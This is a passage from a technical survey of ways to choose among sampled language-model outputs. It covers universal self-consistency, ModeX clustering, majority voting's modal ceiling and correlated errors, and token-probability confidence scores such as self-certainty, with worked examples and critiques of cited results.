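USC did somewhat better with a larger model. With Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, it averaged 90.1%, compared with 86.2% for a random pick, and its accuracy on six short-answer benchmarks nearly equalled that of voting (82.5% to 82.7%). With the 8-billion-parameter model, USC was well behind voting (67.7% to 72.2%). These replications used open models from 2024 and 2025, so they don't settle how well a 2026 frontier model counts agreement among 64 long texts. A longer context window would remove the dashes in the table but might not prevent the decline before them.

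USC also has two drawbacks that voting avoids. The model must read every candidate again, which added 7% to 18% to the running time in Oh and Lee's tests with ten candidates. USC returns only the index of the chosen response, whereas a vote gives the winner's share as well, a rough measure of confidence. The lack of this measure matters in the training described in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026). On free-form tasks, a frozen model picks the response most consistent with the majority, and every response identical to it receives a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The rewards can therefore be the same whether the responses nearly all agree or barely agree.

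### When the prompt asks for something other than agreement

Chen and colleagues also changed a single criterion in the prompt, asking for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one. On GovReport, a set of long government reports, the ROUGE-1 score was 38.8 with greedy decoding, 40.2 with the usual USC prompt and 42.4 with the changed prompt. The corresponding scores on SummScreen were 30.6, 31.7 and 33.0.

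A model can judge how detailed a summary is without seeing the other candidates, so the changed prompt asks for a judgement of quality and no longer tests for consensus. Selecting for detail gained more than twice as much as selecting for agreement. Part of the gain may come from the metric, because the reference summaries in GovReport run to about 500 words and a fuller summary has more chances to share words with them. Chen and colleagues did not separate this effect from an improvement in quality.

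Even the usual prompt leaves room for judging quality, since it first tells the model to evaluate the responses. Oh and Lee's version asked for the most "consistent and plausible" one. On TruthfulQA with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, USC chose from the largest group less often than Oh and Lee's own selector (86.5% against 94.1%), yet its answers were true more often (50.6% against 48.8%). Oh and Lee attribute such cases to biases in the scoring rule that happen to help, not to better detection of the majority. When USC beats a vote, then, the model may be using its own judgment of the answers, and any faults in that judgment will affect its choice.

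### ModeX: clustering without a model call

*ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) selects a response in four steps, comparing the texts by their words without using the model.

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of responses. The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items in both together. ModeX computes it for single words, for pairs of consecutive words and for runs of three, then adds the three values, so the total lies between 0 and 3.
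2. Treat the responses as points in a network, with these similarities as the strengths of the links, and split the network in two where it is weakest.
3. Check whether the split is a clean one. If it is, keep the side with more responses and return to step 2. If not, undo the split.
4. Return the response with the highest total similarity to the others in the remaining group.

The split in step 2 uses the Fiedler vector, which gives each response i a number f_i. The numbers must add up to zero and their squares to one, and subject to that they minimise

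½ · Σ A_ij (f_i − f_j)², summed over all i and j

where A_ij is the similarity of responses i and j. A large A_ij makes it costly to give i and j different numbers, so similar responses end up close together. Responses with f_i ≥ 0 go to one side and the rest to the other.

Step 3 measures the split by its conductance, φ, which is the total strength of the links that cross the split divided by the total link strength of whichever side has less. Links inside a side count twice, once for each end. A low φ means the two sides are weakly connected. ModeX accepts a split if φ is below 0.8. If the two sides have the same number of responses, it keeps the side with stronger links.

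### Five responses, step by step

Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer, and the model gives five responses:

- A: You can freeze cooked rice
- B: You cannot freeze cooked rice
- C: You cannot freeze cooked rice safely
- D: Yes, rice freezes well
- E: Yes, rice freezes very well

A and B share four of their six distinct words, two of six word pairs and one of five three-word runs, so their similarity is 0.67 + 0.33 + 0.20 = 1.20. A and D share only the word "rice", one of their eight distinct words, so their similarity is 0.125. The table leaves out each response's similarity to itself.

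| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1.20 | 1.02 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| B | 1.20 | – | 2.38 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| C | 1.02 | 2.38 | – | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.11 | – | 1.45 |
| E | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.45 | – |

The Fiedler vector is between 0.36 and 0.37 for A, B and C and about −0.55 for D and E. The links between these two groups add up to about 0.7. Dividing this by the total for D and E, about 3.6, gives a φ of 0.19, and ModeX keeps A, B and C.

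The next split would separate A from B and C. All of A's links cross this split, so the two quantities in the ratio are equal and φ is 1. ModeX therefore stops with three responses. Within the group, B has a total similarity of 3.58, C has 3.41 and A has 2.22, so ModeX returns B, "You cannot freeze cooked rice."

Three of the five responses (A, D and E) say that rice can be frozen. A vote on meaning would have returned one of those, as would USC if the model counted correctly. ModeX grouped A with the two responses that contradict it, because it treats "can" and "cannot" like any other pair of different words. With A included, that group outnumbered D and E.

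### Comparison with minimum Bayes risk decoding

ModeX ends with minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding over only the final group of responses, using the summed Jaccard similarity as the utility function. If ModeX accepts no split, it chooses the same response as MBR decoding over all the samples. In the rice example, MBR decoding over all five responses also returns B, so the split did not affect the choice.

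The split matters when MBR decoding would return a mixture of two groups, as in the router example. Comparing responses only within one group removes the support that the mixture had from the other. Choi and Li also show that a response's total similarity to its group estimates how densely the samples lie around it, provided that Jaccard similarity behaves like the smoothing functions used in statistics. In this sense, ModeX looks for the region where responses are densest.

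The stopping rule can fail when the network leaves out self-similarity, as above, because any split that isolates a single response then has a φ of exactly 1. One garbled response could therefore stop the procedure at the first step, even if the other 15 formed two clear groups, and ModeX would fall back on plain MBR decoding.

Evidence on whether clustering helps is mixed. Ontalvilla and colleagues clustered text embeddings with a different method and compared this with taking the response nearest to the centre of all the samples, which is in effect MBR decoding with embedding similarity. On MATH with 256 samples from Llama, both methods reached 63.9%. With Qwen, clustering reached 89.9%, while taking the response nearest to the overall centre reached only 85.3%, less than a percentage point above picking at random. They describe the two methods as nearly equivalent, but that holds only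 for Llama.

### What similarity measures miss

Word overlap also gives no special weight to a changed number, as in the ferry example. Comparing runs of words hardly helps, since replacing one word alters at most two pairs and three runs of three. In a solution of several hundred words, a different final answer barely lowers the similarity. ModeX still improved on a single response in maths in Choi and Li's tests, probably because a wrong answer usually follows from different steps. Word overlap also underrates the similarity of paraphrases, such as A and D, which Choi and Li list as a limitation.

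Word overlap did better than embeddings in Choi and Li's comparison. With 16 candidates from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reached 78.0% on 300 maths problems, against 71.3% and 70.7% for two kinds of embedding and 71.0% for a single response. The 78.0% should be treated with some caution because, in their main results, a selector based on token probabilities has the same maths score and the same four summarisation scores as ModeX, which looks like a copying error in one of the rows. The result may also depend on the embedding model. Ontalvilla and colleagues used a much larger embedding model, and their clustering raised Llama's accuracy on MATH from 52.8% to 63.9%.

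Comparing whole texts still lost accuracy. When Ontalvilla and colleagues clustered only the extracted final answers, accuracy rose to 69.2%, and ordinary voting reached 71.9%. Two correct solutions can differ in their reasoning, and embeddings of the whole text reflect those differences as well as differences in the final answer.

Oh and Lee trained a similarity measure by appending six new tokens to each finished response and adjusting only those tokens' embeddings, so that responses with the same final answer ended up close together in the model's hidden states. Training requires knowing which responses agree, but not which are correct. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the resulting selector chose from the largest group of agreeing responses 93.0% of the time, against 79.1% for USC and 80.3% for a measure of weighted word overlap. On MATH, its accuracy matched that of voting (52.6%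 to 52.5%). On the free-form version of TruthfulQA, it was slightly behind USC (43.5% to 44.2%), so finding the majority more reliably did not make the answers more truthful.

### Merging samples into a new text

Returning one response discards correct details that appear only in the others, so some methods write a new text from all the samples. Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025), in *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, line up five responses word by word with an algorithm that biologists use to compare protein sequences. This produces a consensus graph, where stretches shared by every response alternate with passages where they differ. A second language model groups the differing passages by meaning. The method then keeps whatever appears in a chosen share of the responses, and the second model repairs the grammar. On biographies, this raised the share of claims that a reference text supports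 by up to 31% according to the abstract, or 56% according to the introduction. Combining steps from different solutions would break a mathematical argument, so for maths Ghosh and colleagues use the points of disagreement to show the model where to check its work. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a looser form of merging, in which one model reads several agents' notes on a visual puzzle and weighs the majority view and the dissent. A merged text can be better than every sample, so oracle selection is not an upper limit for these methods, but the rewriting can introduce errors. In 25 biographies that Ghosh and colleagues checked, the rewriting added no claims and dropped one.

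## When most samples share the same wrong answer

Agreement between samples shows which answer a model tends to give. If that answer is wrong, majority voting returns it, and drawing more samples makes this outcome more certain. Minimum Bayes risk decoding and universal self-consistency have the same weakness because they also favour what most candidates have in common. Majority voting is the easiest case to analyse because two final answers either match or do not.

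### The modal-answer ceiling

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. The remaining 15% is spread over many different wrong answers, each too rare to win. In n samples, the correct answer trails the common wrong answer by 0.05n votes on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.8475n), where 0.8475 is 0.40 + 0.45 − 0.05². The average gap grows in proportion to n but the standard deviation only in proportion to √n, so with enough samples the wrong answer almost always wins the vote. The first row of the table is exact, and the others treat the gap as normally distributed.

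| Samples | Average deficit in votes | Standard deviation | Chance that the vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 40% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 33% |
| 256 | 12.8 | 14.7 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 29.1 | 4% |

Ten samples contain at least one correct answer 99% of the time, so oracle selection would almost always succeed on this question.

*Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives an upper limit on the probability that the vote is right, without relying on the normal approximation. If the correct answer has probability p and a wrong answer has a higher probability q, the limit with n samples is exp(−n(√q − √p)²). In this example, the limit is 23% with 1,000 samples and less than one in a million with 10,000.

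A model's modal answer is the one to which it gives the highest probability. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) includes a proof that the vote returns the modal answer with probability at least 1 − (m − 1) · exp(−nγ²/2), where n is the number of samples, m is the number of possible answers, and γ is the modal answer's lead over the next one. This bound holds whether the modal answer is right or wrong.

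The winner's share of the votes doesn't indicate whether it is correct either. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that, as the number of samples grows, this share converges to the probability of the most likely answer, 45% in the example, whichever answer is correct. With few samples, the share is higher on average because the winner is whichever answer happened to come up most often. With a single sample, it is always 100%.

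As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting on a benchmark approaches the share of questions whose modal answer is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this limit the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*, and they use it to explain why voting barely improved between 100 and 10,000 samples in the tests by Brown and colleagues.

The word "ceiling" is slightly misleading, because accuracy can rise above this level before settling there. Suppose half the questions in a benchmark are like the one above, and on the other half the correct answer also has 40% but four wrong answers have 15% each. A single sample is right 40% of the time. Voting over 64 samples is right on about 99% of the questions with scattered errors and 33% of those with one strong wrong answer, or 66% overall. With 1,000 samples the average falls to 52%, and in the limit it is 50%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to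 Agentic AI* (2026) lists steady improvement with more samples as a property of majority voting, but this benchmark is a counterexample.

Both halves of the benchmark have the same single-sample accuracy, so a record of which samples were right is not enough to predict how accurate voting will be. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) points out that calculating voting accuracy from stored test results also requires knowing which wrong answers matched. Without the answers themselves, one can only calculate a range for that accuracy.

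Bay and Yearick recommend stopping sampling early, since the vote has usually settled within a few dozen samples. But when the two leading answers are close, as in the first example, a third of votes over 64 samples still pick the less common answer, which is correct in that example.

### Independent samples and correlated errors

In ordinary sampling, each run starts from the same prompt and makes its own random draws, so on a given question the second sample is equally likely to be right whether the first was right or wrong. Bay and Yearick report that the dependence within a question is close to zero. Research on voting often describes a model's errors as correlated, which can wrongly suggest that the samples for one question influence each other.

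Samples that are independent on each question can still be correlated across a pool of questions. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the other half. If the first sample is wrong, the question is probably hard, so the second sample is probably wrong too. Over all the questions, two samples are both right 41% of the time, the average of 0.9² and 0.1². Each sample is right 50% of the time, so if they were uncorrelated, both would be right only 25% of the time. The correlation is (0.41 − 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64.

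Survey statisticians met this problem long ago, because ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten strangers. They convert the number of responses n into an effective number,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two responses. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.64, 64 samples per question have an effective number of about 1.5. To estimate the model's average accuracy, a tester would do better to try new questions than to repeat the same ones.

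Bay and Yearick stress that the formula doesn't describe voting. On the easy questions, a vote over 64 samples is almost certain to be right. On the hard ones, the result depends on whether the 90% of samples that are wrong agree with each other. ρ doesn't measure that, because it only distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, tested GPT-4o-mini on hard maths problems. A single draw was right 64.1% of the time, and a majority vote of 17 draws was right 63.9% of the time. If the draws were independent and each had a 64.1% chance of being right on every problem, the majority would be right about 89% of the time. Shu takes the shortfall as a sign of correlated draws, but independent draws would give the same result if the model were nearly always right on some problems and nearly always wrong on the rest.

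Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, applied the formula to eight attempts at a single problem in a maths competition. Nitarach estimated ρ from the number of correct attempts on each problem, got a negative value in all 19 cases, and concluded that wrong answers scatter. The estimate could not have come out any other way. With v correct attempts out of N, the estimator is

[v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − (v/N)²] / [(v/N)(1 − v/N)]

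which simplifies to −1/(N − 1) for every v between 1 and N − 1. That is −0.5 for three attempts and −0.143 for eight, the same values that Nitarach reports. The figures say nothing about whether the wrong answers scattered.

The formula suits a panel of different models that each vote once on many items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, on choosing the better response in 1,133 pairs with known answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the effective number of judges is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. When the paper compared two sets of responses, counting every vote as separate evidence produced a significant difference in up to 28% of comparisons where counting each item once did not.

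Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. On 400 pairs, the ten judges had an effective number of 3.75, and their vote was right 60.3% of the time, with ties counted as errors. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) had an error correlation of 0.56 and an effective number of only 1.4. Their vote was right 93.3% of the time because they made far fewer errors, although they shared more of the errors they did make.

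### Voting on questions without a checker

Maths and code have answers that a program can check, and most research on voting uses them. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, asked whether voting also makes models more truthful where no such check exists. They took five open models, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, and drew 25 answers per question from each, at 25 times the cost of a single answer. The abstract counts five benchmarks, but the results cover four:

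- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions, of which they used the 35 with a yes-or-no answer
- BoolQ, with 100 yes-or-no questions of fact
- Com2Sense, with 100 descriptions that either make sense or do not
- Predict-the-Future, with 100 questions about events after the models' training data ended.

The models were prompted to answer with a single word. Each table cell gives the average accuracy of one sample, followed by the accuracy of a vote over 25 samples, both in percent.

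| Model | HLE | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Predict-the-Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.3 / 28.7 | 61.1 / 61.0 | – | 52.6 / 53.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.1 / 11.7 | 74.0 / 79.9 | 62.5 / 38.9 | 50.1 / 49.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.7 / 8.7 | 80.1 / 80.0 | 65.0 / 41.2 | 49.3 / 45.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2 / 25.1 | 74.8 / 77.0 | 51.7 / 28.3 | 49.8 / 50.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4 / 20.2 | 69.9 / 69.9 | 75.6 / 77.1 | 51.8 / 52.1 |

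Outside Com2Sense, voting changed accuracy by less than six points in either direction, which is within the margin of error of about nine points either way for a vote on 100 questions. Every method did about as well as guessing on the forecasts. The models did much worse than guessing on HLE, probably in part because the benchmark's makers had kept questions that leading models of the time got wrong.

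The three large losses on Com2Sense look like a processing error. For GPT-OSS-120B's figures to be right, the correct answer must have received about 40% of the votes, on average, on the questions that the vote got wrong. The winning answer would then often change from one set of 25 samples to the next. Yet when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, the winning answer changed on only 1.5% of Com2Sense questions.

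Their explanation is that models share mistakes. They also combined votes from the five models, 125 per question, and found no consistent gain. To test whether shared knowledge was the cause, they gave the models random 32-character strings and told them to choose A, B, C or D, with no correct choice. Some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. This shows that different models have similar habits, but it doesn't explain why 25 samples from one model fail to help. That only requires the model's most common answer to be wrong.

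The test covers only yes-or-no questions. A correct answer to such a question needs more than half the votes to win, which in one respect makes this the least favourable setting for voting, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call it the most favourable. One-word answers also contain no reasoning in which samples could make different mistakes.

They attribute the success of voting in maths to verifiers that filter out wrong answers. But a majority vote uses no verifier, so its gains must come from how the answers are distributed. They measured this distribution on 128 MATH problems with 200 samples each. The vote was wrong on 3.9% to 25.8% of the problems, depending on the model. On those problems, the most common wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of the wrong responses, so the vote usually failed by a wide margin.

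### Reasoning makes errors more alike

Most recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. To measure the effect of this reasoning, Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Switching it within the same model avoids the differences in training and size that would affect a comparison with an older model. Each model answered each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off.

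Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the collision index is the sum of n_a(n_a − 1) over all distinct wrong answers, divided by n(n − 1). For example, if six samples are wrong and four give 12, one gives 15 and one gives 7, the index is (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.4. An index of 1 means that all the wrong samples agree, and 0 means that no two do.

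| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC (competition maths) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, four options) | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge, ten options) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

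Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, the smaller model gave 522 different answers without reasoning and 339 with it. A model that reasons also makes fewer mistakes, so the averages for the two modes cover different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes produced at least two errors. Reasoning still raised the index in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

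Reasoning makes shared errors more common among a model's mistakes, which ought to make voting less useful, but the effect on accuracy is hard to see. Reasoning also removes many of the problems on which shared errors matter. The distribution of wrong answers can change the result of a vote when fewer than half of the samples are correct, but not when most are. Fewer than half were correct on 36.9% of problems without reasoning and on 13.6% with it.

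Althoubi compared the gain from voting in four reasoning models and four non-reasoning models. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. But the reasoning models started near 95%, so they had less room to improve, and voting cut errors by 25% in both groups. On problems where only a minority of samples were correct, the vote was still right 9.8% of the time for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

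Althoubi also tested whether giving confident samples more weight could correct shared errors, using seven weighting methods based on signals such as the probability of the answer, the length of the response and the output of a probe. Across eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations beat plain majority voting after a correction for the number of tests. Before the correction, only five looked significant, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

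Weighting seldom changed the outcome. The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of the rest. Althoubi tested only votes of eight samples and did not test methods that discard low-confidence samples before the vote.

### Where voting still gains

Voting works when a model's most common answer is right but many individual samples are wrong, as is often the case for weaker models on moderately hard problems. In an early test of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, voting over 40 samples raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller gains with small open models: from 74.2% to 80.8% on GSM8K, from 46.9% to 51.3% on MATH and from 61.6% to 68.3% on MMLU,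 a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On the harder AMC problems, accuracy rose only from 11.7% to 12.5%.

On programming problems, Shu found that a majority of 25 samples was right 73.8% of the time, compared with 68.3% for a single sample. The votes were marks of right or wrong, which require an answer key, so these figures show what agreement could achieve, not what a deployed vote would score.

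*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) also found that, within a benchmark, voting helped on easy questions and was neutral or harmful on hard ones. On one group of GPQA questions, which GPT-4.1-mini answered correctly 24% of the time, voting lowered accuracy by one point, with an interval from −4 to +2. A modest average gain on a benchmark can therefore combine larger gains on some questions with losses on others.

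High agreement makes an answer more likely to be right, but not dependably right. In the same tests, the consensus answer was right 59% of the time in the 20% of GPT-4.1's GPQA runs with the highest agreement, about 1.2 times the accuracy of a single sample. Some of that agreement may have nothing to do with the science. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding (2026) in which the samples had partly agreed on a position in the list of options, and shuffling the options cut majority accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 50% to 29%.

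### Overturning a wrong majority

Raising the temperature to make samples disagree more does little. Across the four benchmarks of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, going from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the winning answer in 2.9% of cases. Nitarach varied the prompts instead, telling some attempts to start with small cases and others to work backwards. On 50 olympiad-level problems, eight attempts with the same prompt solved 39.3 on average over 21 runs. Two attempts with each of four prompts solved 38, which is within the usual variation between runs.

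The competition's hosts found that 20 attempts by the same model included a correct answer to about 45.5 of the 50 problems. That is about six more than the score with eight attempts. Nitarach attributes the gap to selection, though part of it comes from the additional attempts.

The surprisingly popular algorithm, which researchers developed for human crowds, aims to find the correct answer when only a minority knows it. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of people say yes and 20% correctly say no. Each person also predicts how many will say yes. Those who are wrong expect 95% and those who know the answer expect 80%, so the average prediction is 92%. "Yes" got fewer votes than predicted, so the algorithm returns "no".

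The algorithm needs voters who know the truth and also know that others don't. Samples from one model come from the same distribution, so they include no separate group of experts. On BoolQ, the algorithm's accuracy was within about two points of plain voting for every model. On HLE, it was within about two points for four models. For the fifth, it was five points better, which is a difference of about two questions.

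*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes a method that cuts a finished response partway through, has the model write a new ending, and gives more weight to answers that recur. Suppose there are only two answers, with 40% of responses right and 60% wrong. If a new ending reproduces the right answer 90% of the time and the wrong one only 50% of the time, then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66% of the new endings are right, and the correct answer wins. A theorem in the paper covers this two-answer case. But if the wrong answer also recurs 90% of the time, only 42% of the new endings are right and the vote still fails. The method therefore works for unstable errors but not for mistakes the model makes consistently.

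*ARBITER* (2026) defaults to the majority answer, then gathers further evidence from the same model and counts only evidence that supports another answer. It beat plain voting in eight of nine test settings. Defaulting to the majority matters because correct majorities are usually more common than wrong ones, so a method that overturns majorities too readily will do more harm than good.

Yang and colleagues had several copies of a model work on a problem together, then compared ways of choosing the final answer. On GSM8K, a language model with no training as a judge chose the right answer in 6.7% of the cases where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, but it also overturned 10.4% of the right majorities. At those rates, the judge improves on voting only if cases with a right minority are more than one and a half times as common as right majorities. In their main test, the judge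 scored 83.2% and plain voting 83.5%.

Yang and colleagues' method merges the steps that the responses share and has a judge, the auditor, compare the responses only where they diverge. It chose the right answer in 65.4% of the cases where the majority was wrong and a wrong answer in 2.7% of the cases where the majority was right, which raised accuracy to 87.4%. But they trained the auditor on problems with known answers, so it is the kind of learned verifier that voting was meant to replace.

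A second model can help without special training if it is strong on the contested questions. Shu replaced one of seven votes from GPT-4o-mini with a verdict from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One vote can change a majority only when the margin is a single vote, which happened in 59 of 570 cases. Accuracy rose by 24.2 points in those cases and by about 2.5 points overall. An extra draw from GPT-4o-mini did not improve accuracy. GPT-4o-mini was right 65% of the time overall but only 44% of the time in the close cases. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts lowered DeepSeek's accuracy in close cases by 11.2 points. When Shu counted the actual answers, as a deployed vote would, that loss shrank to 0.9 points, which could be chance, while the gain from DeepSeek's verdicts remained.

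## Confidence scores computed from token probabilities

Majority voting uses only each candidate's final answer. Token probabilities provide a separate confidence score for each candidate. Returning the candidate with the highest score doesn't require comparing the candidates' answers, so the method works on free text as well as on answers that a program can match.

### Four measures

Suppose a candidate has T tokens. At position t, let p_t(j) be the probability that the model gave to token j, and let y_t be the token it drew. The vocabulary contains V tokens, and all logarithms are natural. The average log-probability is

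(1/T) · Σ log p_t(y_t), summed over the T positions

The average log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities divided by T, the number of tokens. It is high when most of the sampled tokens had a high probability. Dividing by T removes most of the advantage that short responses have in total probability.

Perplexity contains the same information in another form:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability)

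If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its average log-probability is −0.34 and its perplexity is 1.41, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 1.4 equally likely tokens at each step. The candidate with the lowest perplexity always has the highest average log-probability, so a selector can use either score.

Entropy uses the whole distribution at each position, including the tokens that the model did not draw:

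H_t = −Σ p_t(j) · log p_t(j), summed over the V tokens

The entropy H_t of the model's next-token distribution at position t is zero when one token has all the probability and log V when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. The average of H_t over the positions gives a score for the response, and a lower value means more confidence.

Self-certainty is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the uniform distribution U from the model's distributions:

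self-certainty = (1/T) · Σ KL(U ‖ p_t) = −(1/(T·V)) · Σ Σ log(V · p_t(j))

The double sum runs over all positions and all tokens. The score is zero if every token has probability 1/V, and it grows as the distributions move away from uniform.

A position's entropy and self-certainty do not depend on which token the model drew there. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 97% but draws another with a probability of 1%. This adds −4.6 to the sum of log-probabilities instead of −0.03, but does not change the position's entropy or self-certainty. An unlikely draw changes these two scores only through its effect on later positions.

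### Why Kang and colleagues preferred self-certainty

Kang and colleagues compared these measures, and two others closely related to entropy, on LiveBench-Math, a set of maths questions released after the model they tested. They drew 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, excluded those without an extractable answer, and picked the most confident of 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. Accuracy kept rising up to 64 candidates with self-certainty, but levelled off or fell after 16 with every other measure.

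Perplexity also gave high confidence to responses that never reached an answer, most of which had fallen into repetition or stopped early. Repeated text is easy to predict from earlier copies, so its tokens have high probabilities. In a test with 64 responses to each level-4 MATH problem, self-certainty gave these unfinished responses low scores and separated correct from incorrect responses more clearly than perplexity did.

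Every measure except self-certainty also tended to rise with response length, so selecting by these measures favours longer responses, even though length may be unrelated to correctness. This bias is the more likely reason these measures did poorly on LiveBench-Math, because the accuracy comparison there left out responses without an answer.

On MATH, average self-certainty fell as problems became harder, for both correct and incorrect responses. Self-certainty can still rank candidates for one prompt, but a fixed threshold across prompts would partly reflect problem difficulty.

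Kang and colleagues also show mathematically that a small training step to make a token likelier raises self-certainty at that position exactly when the token's probability exceeds the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. For the distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.05, 0.05), that sum is 0.455, so training towards the first token raises self-certainty and training towards the second initially lowers it. They conclude that ordinary training, which makes the desired tokens likelier, tends to raise self-certainty. The argument supports a link between self-certainty and what the model has learned, but a model that has learned a mistake would also be more certain of it.

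### The influence of very unlikely tokens

A four-token example shows that self-certainty can differ from confidence in the everyday sense. In the first distribution below, one token is much more likely than the others. In the second, two tokens have similar probabilities and the others have almost none.

| Measure | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.5, 0.499998, 0.000001, 0.000001) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the likeliest token | −0.03 | −0.69 |
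| Entropy (lower means more confident) | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Self-certainty | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| Self-certainty over the top two tokens only | 1.6 | 0.0 |

For the first distribution, V · p is 3.88 for one token and 0.04 for each of the other three. The logarithms are 1.36 and −3.22, so the sum over the four tokens is −8.30, and dividing by −4 gives a score of 2.1. For the second distribution, the two leading tokens contribute 0.69 each and the two negligible ones −12.43 each. The sum is −23.47, and dividing by −4 gives a score of 5.9.

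Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight. The logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number, so the score depends mostly on how close to zero the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are. Entropy weights each token by its probability, so the unlikely ones hardly affect it.

The imbalance is greater with a real vocabulary. Llama 3.1's has about 128,000 tokens, so the two most likely tokens account for only two of that many equally weighted terms. If the other tokens evenly share a total probability ε, self-certainty is almost exactly −log ε, regardless of how the top two split the rest. Self-certainty is then 3.5 when ε is 3% and 13.8 when ε is one in a million.

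The same conclusion follows from a formula in the proof by Kang and colleagues. A model computes a number called a logit for each token and converts the logits into probabilities. As the logit of token k rises, self-certainty changes at the rate p(k) − 1/V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The rate is positive for any token with above-average probability, so raising the logit of a close rival to the leading token raises the score, even though it makes the next token harder to predict.

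In practice, a model that gives one next token a high probability usually gives very little to all the others, which may be why the score works as well as it does. The example shows only that the two don't always occur together.

Many implementations leave out the least likely tokens because storing 128,000 numbers for every token takes a lot of space. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) keeps the 25 most likely tokens at each position, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and measures the distance from a uniform distribution over those 25. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the top 20. Such a score compares the leading tokens with each other and omits more than 99.9% of the terms in the original formula. In the last row of the table, keeping only the top two tokens reverses the ranking of the two distributions.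 DeepConf (Fu and colleagues, 2025) also uses only the top tokens. Its confidence at each position is the negative average log-probability of the top k tokens, and it then uses the scores from parts of the response, such as the least confident tenth.

Results for a truncated score are weak evidence about the full score, and vice versa. If a service returns probabilities for only the most likely tokens at each step, its users can compute only a truncated score. The full score also requires the probabilities from before any filtering, because top-p sampling sets the probabilities of all but the most likely tokens to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

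### Rank-weighted voting

When answers can be compared, confidence can weight the votes. Kang and colleagues rank the n candidates by self-certainty and give the candidate at rank r

v(r) = (n − r + 1)^p votes

where rank 1 is the most confident and the exponent p is a setting, not a probability. The answer with the most votes in total wins. They call this Borda voting, after an election method in which each candidate receives points according to rank.

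Suppose there are six candidates. The most confident gives the answer 12, the next two give 15 and the three least confident give 18.

| p | Votes for 12 | Votes for 15 | Votes for 18 | Winner |
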